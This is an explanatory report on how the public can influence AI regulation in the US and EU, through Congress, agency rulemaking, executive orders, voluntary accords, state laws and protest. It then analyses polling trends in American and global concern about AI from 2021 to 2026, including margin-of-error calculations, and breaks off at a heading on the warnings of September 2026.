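# Public Opinion, Lobbying and Protest over AI Regulation

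## Who makes the rules for AI, and where can the public take part?

AI regulation is the body of laws, official rules and public promises that govern how companies build, test, sell and use artificial intelligence. Much of the current dispute concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which only a few companies can make. People outside government try to shape the rules through legal channels, meaning lawful routes such as voting, writing to officials, suing, petitioning and demonstrating. The public's influence depends a good deal on the kind of rule, because some kinds give outsiders several ways to take part and others give them none.

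A channel for public participation can be open in three senses. It may give people the *right to speak*, which means they can lawfully state their views and nobody may punish them for it. It may give them a *chance of being heard*, which means someone with authority over the decision considers their views, whether from legal duty or by choice. And it may give them the *power to change the result*, alone or with others, even when the officials in charge would have preferred something else. A person can have one of these without the others. Someone who writes to the White House every week for a year may have only the right to speak, and a voter who never speaks publicly still has a small share of the power to change the result.

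Ruth, a hypothetical schoolteacher in Ohio, wants a rule that no company may release a frontier model until an independent evaluator has tested it for dangerous abilities.

### Federal statutes

The strongest rule Ruth could get is a federal statute, a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs (or, rarely, that Congress passes over a veto). No federal statute requires such testing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious proposals at the start of December, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori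 Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the loosest, with no binding federal safety standards.

Ruth can call her representative, write to her senators and visit their offices. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects her right to do so, but the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that policymakers need not listen or respond. Committee chairs choose who testifies, and party leaders largely choose which bills come to a vote, so a bill can clear committee and still stall. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

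Professional lobbyists try to influence the same officials. Lobbying is direct contact with officials, usually by paid representatives, to influence a law, rule or decision. Companies do a great deal of it, but other groups lobby too. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Cause, the Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter asking the Senate to require independent audits of AI models. That is close to what Ruth is demanding, and if she donates to one of these groups, she helps pay for its lobbying. Lobbying carries no formal power, but it improves a group's chance of being heard.

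Ruth's vote carries some power, but very little, and an election settles many questions at once. The public's influence on any one issue therefore depends largely on its salience, which is how much the issue weighs with people when they vote or act, rather than which side they take. If all of Ruth's neighbours favour AI testing but choose their candidate on the price of groceries, the candidate can ignore testing without losing their votes. Money also influences elections, often through a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

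### Agency rules

Statutes tend to be broad, and Congress leaves much of the detail to federal agencies, which turn laws into binding, detailed rules through a process called rulemaking. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take written comments from anyone and consider them before finishing the rule. This procedure is called notice and comment. An agency that skips it risks losing in court. *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (2021), a guide by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes how a judge can send the agency back to start again.

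At this step Ruth has the right to comment, and the agency must by law consider what she writes, though it does not have to agree. When the Federal Register (2014), the government's official journal, opened an online comment form, its staff told users that agencies do not simply count the comments for and against, so ten thousand people who agree with Ruth would not automatically outweigh one company that disagrees.

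She can't comment on a proposed rule on pre-release testing because there isn't one. An agency can bind companies only where Congress has given it the authority, and Congress has not yet passed any of the three bills. She can petition an agency to start a rulemaking, but the agency may refuse. She can also respond to a request for information, in which an agency asks for the public's views but doesn't have to issue a binding rule.

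Critics of this system often speak of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The worry applies especially to AI because the companies hold much of the technical knowledge that a regulator needs. But capture is easier to allege than to show. Tran and colleagues cite a caution from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a rule matching one group's wishes does not by itself prove that the group captured the regulator, since the rule might have been a good idea anyway.

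### Executive orders

An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has legal effect only if it rests on a power given to the president by the Constitution or Congress. The president does not have to seek public comment. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, found that neither the Constitution nor any statute sets out a general procedure for issuing one. Presidents usually follow a procedure that President Kennedy set by order in 1962, but they face no legal consequence for ignoring it. A draft goes to the White House budget office, which circulates it among the agencies, then to the Justice Department for legal review, and then to the president. There are commonly three drafts and three rounds of comments, all within the government.

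The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president's own actions, but the act does generally apply to the agencies that carry them out. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Can a President Amend Regulations by Executive Order?* (2018), an agency that makes or changes a rule on the president's instructions will probably still have to go through notice and comment. An executive order can therefore lead to a public comment period if it results in a binding rule.

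Executive Order 14409 comes nearest to Ruth's wish, but it leads to no such rule. President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. In it, he told the security agencies to build a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence, and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. This is a form of testing before release, but it covers only cyber abilities, and the company decides whether to join. Under its own terms, the order authorises no mandatory licensing and creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

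The agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House then declined to disclose what was in it or who had seen it, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, according to the CBS News report *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The big AI companies had read it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), while open-source developers had largely missed the preview and a coalition of left and right was asking for publication. The government had no obligation to consult anyone, and it chose which firms to consult. There may be sound reasons to keep a test of hacking ability secret, but they apply less well to the question of who decides. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*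 (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and rules on which models cross it, with no outside check.

It is unclear how voluntary this is. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the administration had separately required the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's approval requirement is in effect a formal version of what the administration already does. If they are right, officials have more control over releases than the order's text suggests, and Ruth cannot see them using it.

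Americans can vote for president every four years, and that vote can quickly affect executive orders. President Biden signed a long order on AI safety in October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Voluntary commitments

Companies also make promises. In late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In early December they agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord is nonbinding, as Political Wire's news summary *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control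 Deadlines* (2026) notes.

Ruth has no legal right to take part at any step, but she can complain, cancel a subscription, or buy a share and ask a question at the annual meeting. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers had already told the Senate that voluntary commitments cover only what the companies allow. The best argument for voluntary commitments is speed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, if Congress passes it, whereas the accord's deadline for hiring auditors falls about three months after the signing.

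### State laws and local permits

There is little federal law on AI, so the states have done most of the legislating. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, every state considered AI bills in 2025 and 38 adopted some. Most of these laws deal with particular uses of AI, such as in hiring or health care. California, New York and Illinois have gone further by enacting laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

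State legislatures are easier to reach than Congress. In many states, committees will hear anyone who signs up to testify, and in some, including Ohio, citizens can propose a law by petition and put it to a popular vote. This is Ruth's most direct way to change a result, if she can gather enough signatures. But the laws that currently matter most to her come from states where she can't vote. A California law, for example, may well change how a company prepares a model for the whole country.

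Federal law can also override state law, which is called preemption. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but Ropes & Gray point out that the order cannot preempt state law by itself, because it is neither a statute nor a regulation that Congress has authorised. Companies must keep obeying a state law until a court strikes it down. Congress could preempt state laws by statute, but in 2025 it declined to pass a moratorium that would have barred states from making or enforcing AI laws for a period of years. None of the three bills now before Congress would override stronger state rules.

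Towns and counties have a say in AI development through their control over land use. A company that wants to build a data centre usually needs zoning approval or a building permit, and the local board often has to hold a public hearing first. Residents can speak at the hearing, and a few dozen angry ones can sometimes stop a project. The board has authority over noise, water, traffic and the use of the site, but not over whether the model running inside has passed a safety test.

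### The European Union

If Ruth lived in Lyon, the main AI rules would come from an EU regulation, a law that applies directly in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes regulations, and the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers adopt them. The EU adopted its AI Act this way in 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a scramble before adoption to extend the draft to generative models. The Act already meets part of Ruth's demand by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, though developers need no official approval before release.

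The Commission issues guidance explaining how it interprets the regulation, but this guidance does not bind the courts. Independent experts also worked with companies, academics and civil society groups to draft a code of practice for general-purpose models. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

The Commission normally invites public views before it proposes a law, and Ruth could respond online. She could also vote for members of the Parliament, although the Parliament cannot formally propose laws itself. If she and her allies collected a million signatures from at least seven countries, the Commission would have to consider their request for new legislation and give reasons for its reply, but it could still refuse. She could not easily challenge the AI Act in the EU's courts, because a private person must show that a law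 of this kind concerns them directly and individually.

### Protest

If Ruth, in Ohio, has tried all of this and companies still release untested models, she may demonstrate. The First Amendment protects lawful protest. A city may require a permit for a march, but it may not refuse one because officials dislike the message. Ruth may stand outside an AI company's office with a placard, but no one has to listen. Any influence her protest has is indirect and depends on what the people who see it do later.

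If she sits down in the company's doorway, refuses to leave and waits for the police, her protest becomes civil disobedience, which is deliberate, open and non-violent lawbreaking as a form of protest. It is no longer a legal channel, even if she hopes to push officials into using their lawful powers. Violence is a separate category that covers attacks on people, threats of such attacks, and acts such as arson that put people in danger. Setting fire to a data centre at night is not civil disobedience, because it is neither open nor non-violent. A growing number of permitted marches would mean that more people were using a legal channel, so it would not show that people had given up on lawful politics.

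## How have public views of AI risk and regulation changed since 2021?

Ruth's vote and calls to Congress count for more if other people want the same thing, so it matters how many Americans share her worry and whether that number is growing. Most polls can't show growth, because a change in wording can move a result as much as a change in opinion. To measure a trend, a pollster has to ask similar samples the same question, with the same answer options, in different years. Our World in Data, an Oxford-based publisher of statistics, says such long-run data on AI is rare.

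Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, uses only probability samples, for which pollsters such as Pew and Gallup recruit people at random, mostly by writing to randomly chosen addresses. YouGov, a British polling firm, uses an opt-in panel that anyone can join, then weights the answers to match the population. Opt-in polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question. Repeated opt-in polls can still show a trend if the panel's biases stay roughly constant, but the percentages themselves are less reliable.

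### A jump, then a plateau

The most useful American survey series comes from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation that asks people how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for every year since 2021.

| Year | More excited than concerned | Both equally | More concerned than excited |
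| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 18% | 45% | 37% |
| 2022 | 15% | 46% | 38% |
| 2023 | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| 2024 | 11% | 38% | 51% |
| 2025 | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 2026 | 9% | 37% | 52% |

Almost all of the rise in concern came between 2022 and 2023, when the "more concerned" share grew by 14 points, while the share giving the middle answer fell by 10 and the excited share fell by 5. The concerned share has since stayed between 50% and 52%. The excited share was already small in 2021 and has halved since then.

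Pew's 2021 question was slightly different. Roser notes that it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and began with a short definition. Pew treats the results as a single trend, and the jump is about the same size when measured from 2022 instead.

The polling company Ipsos (2026) found a similar pattern in its yearly AI Monitor, which now covers 32 countries. Attitudes shifted suddenly between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the arrival of ChatGPT, and have changed little since.

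Pew ran its latest survey in late June 2026, so it can't reflect autumn events. By late September, the headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggested that opinion was changing again.

### Did concern rise between 2025 and 2026?

Pew's figure rose from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. Pew interviewed 5,023 people the first year and 3,488 the second, and two random samples of that size will usually differ a little even if nobody has changed their mind.

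The size of that random difference is easy to estimate. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the variance (a measure of how much the result would bounce around if the pollster repeated the survey) is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a change between two separate samples, the two variances add up:

- 2025: 0.50 × 0.50 / 5,023 = 0.0000498
- 2026: 0.52 × 0.48 / 3,488 = 0.0000716
- Sum: 0.0001213

The square root of the sum is 0.0110, or 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.2 points. The observed rise was 2 points, so the plausible range for the true change runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 4.2. Because that range includes zero, the change can't be distinguished from noise.

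Weighting makes the real margin of error larger, because counting some respondents more heavily to match the population has the same effect as using a smaller sample. For the 2025 survey, the simple formula gives a margin of 1.4 points, but Pew published a margin of 1.6, according to the Ohio news site Mahoning Matters. If weighting had the same effect in 2026, the margin on the change would be about 2.5 points. However, Pew draws both samples from one panel, so some people probably answered in both years, which would shrink the margin somewhat. With either adjustment, a 2-point change is still not good evidence of a rise.

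By contrast, the jump from 38% to 52% is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Even if both of those surveys had been as small as the one in 2026, the margin of error on the change would have been about 2.3 points, a sixth of the actual difference. Chance alone could plausibly explain a 14-point jump only if each survey had fewer than about 100 respondents.

### Young adults caught up with their elders

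The national figure has barely moved since 2023, but the age groups have. McClain and Park report these shares of each group as more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

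In 2021 young adults were the least worried group, and a quarter of them were mainly excited. By 2026 a majority were mainly concerned, for the first time, and only 11% were mainly excited. Concern among people aged 50 to 64 fell by 12 percentage points from its 2023 peak, and they are now the least worried group. The two changes roughly cancelled out in the overall figure.

Figures for a single age group are less precise than the national ones because they come from fewer interviews. Under-30s are about a fifth of the adult population. If they made up the same share of each Pew sample, the margin of error on their change from 2025 to 2026 would be about 5 points before weighting. Their 8-point rise is larger than that, and it followed another 8-point rise the year before.

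Gallup's yearly survey with Bentley University found the same thing by asking whether AI does more harm than good. According to *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of under-30s who think so was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. That share was 10 points below the national figure in 2023 and 8 points above it in 2026. The share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose, from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026.

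For the public as a whole, the polls disagree about the last two years. Gallup's "more harm than good" share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. YouGov (2025) found that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, a period in which Pew's total did not change. The next spring, YouGov (2026) put the share at 46%, almost unchanged over a year in which Gallup's rose eight points. Pew asks about feelings and the other two ask about effects, which may explain part of the disagreement, but Gallup's and YouGov's questions are similar. The claim that Americans have recently turned against AI is therefore well supported for young adults, on whom Pew and Gallup agree, but weakly supported for everyone else.

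### Jobs in general, and one's own

Expectations about work have worsened too. McClain and Park report that the share of Americans who thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Only 5% expected more jobs in each year. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73% among under-30s and from 58% to 63% among those 65 and over. Gallup asks about the next ten years and finds a higher level but a similar recent rise, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026.

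People worry much less about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 30% of employed Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier and 24% in May 2023. But in five YouGov polls between July 2023 and April 2026, the share of workers worried about losing their job or having their hours or pay cut stayed between 34% and 36%.

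A large majority expects AI to destroy jobs, while about a third of workers fear for their own. Both views can be right, since job losses might fall on a minority or arrive after many of today's workers have retired. The share who fear for their own jobs may be more useful for predicting how these people will vote.

### The parties swapped places

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, Tech Brew (2025) reported. The gap had nearly closed by 2025. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that Democratic concern rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in 2025, while Republican concern fell by 9 points after 2023, to 50%.

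A year later, in June 2026, the gap had reopened in the opposite direction, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans mainly concerned, according to Roser. With about half the sample in each party, the margin of error on the gap is between 3 and 4 points, so a 7-point gap is probably real. Nearly all of the difference came from a change among Democrats, as the Republican figure hardly moved over the year.

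Still, both parties contain about as many worried people as unworried ones, and in both only about one in ten are mainly excited. AI is a long way from dividing Americans as abortion or guns do. The parties have moved apart much further on the question of whom to trust. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* gives the shares with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in US companies to develop and use it responsibly:

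| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| US government | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| US companies | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The White House changed hands between the two surveys, and distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. Many respondents were probably judging the administration in office as much as the government's ability to regulate. The change of administration can't fully explain the split, because the parties also diverged on companies, whose leadership doesn't change with elections, even though overall distrust of companies stayed the same.

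Gallup found that Republicans remain the party group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but the share who do fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest drop of any party group.

### Demand for regulation

The share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Only 12% wanted less. In October, majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more regulation.

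Navigator Research is a progressive polling project that also advises on political messaging, so a reader might want a second source. YouGov's poll in the spring of 2026 found that 75% of respondents wanted AI "much more" or "somewhat more" regulated, while 4% wanted it less regulated. The two polls worded their questions differently, so their percentages aren't comparable, but both found a large majority on the same side.

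The 6-point rise is less certain than the majority. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, a common sample size, the margin of error on the change would be a little over 4 points before weighting and perhaps 5 after it. The rise is probably real, but two polls are weak evidence of a trend. "More regulation" also means more than exists at the time of the poll. Someone who wanted more in 2025 and was satisfied by a new state law in 2026 would no longer be counted in the 66%, even though their view of what the law should be had not changed.

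The priority people give AI has changed more than their opinions about it. Navigator asks people to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, when it was level with crime and taxes. No other issue's share grew as much during the year. Inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and health care (41%) were still far ahead.

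Americans also doubt that the government would regulate AI well. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, describe the overall rise in distrust of federal regulation, from 62% to 67%, as slight. A person can want stricter rules and still expect officials to handle them badly. Ruth's proposal seems to fit these views, since independent experts were the most popular choice when Navigator asked whom people would trust to regulate AI.

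### Fear of extinction

Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are that AI might wipe out the human race. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov 2023). That share fell to 43% by November and to 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. It was 37% in March 2025 and returned to 43% that June.

The fall from 46% to 36% is too large to be noise, but the later rise could be. YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for its June 2025 poll. If the March poll's was similar, the margin on the change is nearly 6 points, about the same as the change itself. Either way, this fear was high in the months after ChatGPT appeared and then faded, while general concern in Pew's surveys stayed where it was.

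Concern that AI could end humanity has since risen again among liberals but not among conservatives. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The national figure is therefore probably above its 2023 level, unless concern among moderates fell sharply.

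Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, 27 points more than the 46% YouGov found in 2023. It is unclear how much of that difference reflects a change in opinion, because the polls used different wording and methods. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which people can much more easily be concerned about than AI actually ending the human race. Quinnipiac also reached a random sample by telephone, while YouGov surveyed its own panel online.

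### Britain, Europe and the rest of the world

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. In the median country, 34% were mainly concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were mainly excited, the South African news site IT-Online reported. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, where about half of adults were mainly concerned. The share who were mainly excited was largest in Israel (29%), followed by South Korea and Sweden (22% each) and Nigeria (20%), according to a summary on Gondola. Being mainly excited was not the most common answer in any country.

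Pew repeated the survey between February and June 2026 with more than 50,000 people in 37 countries (The News International, *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?*, 2026). *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries and has grown in some places. The global medians for 2025 and 2026 aren't directly comparable, because adding 12 countries can change the median even if no one's opinion changes.

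Gallup's survey of 37 countries, published in the same month, found that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Much of the difference from Pew's results probably comes from the questions. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, and many answer that they feel both. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) found that excitement and nervousness are now nearly equal worldwide and that the same people often feel both. Among under-35s, 56% were excited about AI and 52% were nervous, so at least 8% must have been both. Whether a poll counts such people as optimists or worriers can depend on the answer options. Gallup and Pew largely agree on the contrast between rich and poor countries, since *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) also found high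 levels of worry in Western countries.

Worry about AI seems to be rising in Britain, as it is among American liberals. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about the technology. Opinion varies across the European Union. Italians and Greeks were among the most worried people in Pew's 2025 survey and Swedes among the most excited, though the same AI Act covers all three countries. Italians and Americans were equally worried, at 50%, but the United States has no comparable federal statute, so differences in public concern don't explain why Europe has the stricter law.

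## How firm are these views, and what moves them?

If two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI, most of the country seems to agree with Ruth. A senator deciding whether to back her proposal would also want to know whether that majority would hold if the question were worded differently, and whether those people care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote.

### Three polls on the pace of AI

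In September 2026 three pollsters asked Americans about the speed of AI development and got different answers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago (AP-NORC). Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what AI companies should do, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. In a poll for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, half of voters said AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

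| | AP-NORC | Quinnipiac | Bores poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing | 24–28 September | Published 30 September | Published 16 September |
| Respondents | 2,140 adults | Adults | 1,502 registered voters |
| Subject of the question | How fast AI is developing | What companies should do | How fast AI is moving |
| Too fast, or should slow or stop | 64% | 77% | 50% |

The gaps are too large to be due to chance. The AP-NORC and Bores polls differ by 14 points, and the margin of error on that difference is about 4 points. That margin combines the 2.9 points that AP-NORC reports with the 2.5 points that the simple formula gives for the Bores poll.

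The samples also differ in age, but this explains very little of the gap between the polls. Registered voters tend to be older than adults in general, and AP-NORC found more worry among under-30s than among people over 60. Suppose under-30s are 20% of adults and 15% of registered voters, and are 20 points more likely than everyone else to say that AI is moving too fast. The figure for registered voters would then be lower by 0.05 × 20, or 1 point.

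Sponsor bias is also an unlikely explanation. Bores lost a race for Congress in New York after the AI industry made him a top target, so his organisation would presumably have liked a high number, but it got the lowest of the three. Some of its respondents may have answered before hearing the month's warnings about AI.

The remaining possible explanation is the wording of the questions. AP-NORC asked people to judge the current speed, and about a quarter called it about right. Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, and a person might want them to slow down as a precaution without thinking that anything has gone wrong yet. Quinnipiac also offered stopping as an option, which made slowing down look moderate. People who are unsure often avoid the most extreme answer and choose the one next to it.

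The answer options matter even more in polls about a pause. In a Data for Progress poll reported by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% of likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (AI that surpasses human thinking). The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, had found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that AI is safe. But when Quinnipiac offered slowing down as well as stopping, only 30% chose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Perhaps half of the people who accept a pause when a pollster describes one would be content with a slowdown.

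Removing the middle answer has a similar effect. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 80% of voters preferred careful development and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Voters who were happy with the current pace had to choose one of the two. By contrast, Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026) found 35% agreeing that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreeing and 27% neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

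Wording can reverse a result. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, wrote in a memo that voters trust the states over the federal government to regulate AI by more than three to one. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey report from the University of Pennsylvania, 52% of respondents said the federal government should take the lead, 15% said the states should, and 33% weren't sure. People can distrust Washington and still think a national problem needs a national law, so each side in the preemption debate can cite a poll.

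Sponsors can also ask leading questions. In the advocacy group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% agreed that AI could soon be used in dangerous ways. The question gave nuclear weapons and the blackmail of users as examples, which people can agree are dangerous whatever they think of AI.

Some answers depend less on how a poll is designed. After people criticised its first 2023 poll about AI and human extinction, YouGov ran another with 1,000 people. It dropped a question about AI becoming smarter than humans, moved one about pausing research to the end, and started by asking how likely humanity was to die out from any cause. Concern about AI was nearly the same in both polls.

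### Agreeing to safety standards costs nothing

Ruth's idea has the most support in these surveys. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reported that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

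Quinnipiac found that 77% of its respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so to most of them a slowdown was a second benefit rather than a drawback. Respondents also gave up nothing by saying yes, since nobody asked whether they would pay more for an AI service, wait longer for a new medicine or pay taxes to fund the evaluators. The phrase "safety standards" is also vague enough to please both people who want a short checklist and people who want government licensing. Lobbyists and legislators fight mostly over such details, which the 86% figure does not cover.

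Support for AI rules is better evidence of commitment when the poll question names something people would lose. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping America's lead over China, and a majority still preferred the rules (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). But many people may not mind losing the lead very much. In the AP-NORC poll, a little under half of adults considered competition with China a highly important aim for AI policy (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

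Pollsters can also make people choose between policies, which stops them from agreeing to everything. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), mandatory safety and security standards beat every alternative, and having no regulation lost every time. The institute is an advocacy group and chose the alternatives itself, but its result is harder to dismiss than one from a poll that only asks whether people agree with an appealing phrase.

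### Few people put AI first

People can support a rule on AI without considering AI a priority. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

Few of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI among their top issues. Jain found that 25% of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI. That leaves about 2% who expected extinction and did rank it, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen ranked AI. These fractions are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on whether a voter made AI a priority.

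One possible reason is that people don't firmly believe the answers they give pollsters about extinction, or have a distant date in mind. Another is that they see no point in caring. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the AP that he could picture self-driving trucks taking over his route, then added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

Rankings also depend on how pollsters ask. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters, when considering the subject alone, said it was essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. In the Bores poll, AI came last on a list of 13 issues. Navigator lets people pick five issues, so a subject can score respectably if many people would place it fourth or fifth, even if almost nobody would place it first.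 That format can't explain why AI's share tripled in ten months, however.

Priorities can shift quickly once a danger becomes real. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they gave little indication of how much it would hurt Republicans in 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned the ruling.

### Do individuals keep the same view?

A national total can stay the same while millions of people change their minds in opposite directions. Pollsters can detect this only by interviewing the same people more than once. The Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed 1,241 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July.

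The correlation between people's first and second answers about AI's likely impact on the country was 0.64, which means that the first answers account for about 41% of the variation in the second. Some of the remaining variation comes from carelessness or misunderstanding rather than real changes of mind. People's reports of how often they used AI were about as stable, with a correlation of 0.66. This suggests that most respondents had real, though not fixed, views about AI's impact.

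Over those four months, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%. All of that increase was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%. The increase crossed party lines, with Republican opposition growing from 39% to 54%. By then, New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres and protesters were rallying in dozens of states, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*. People can evidently change their views on a specific local question substantially without changing their view of AI as a whole.

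### The warnings of September 2026

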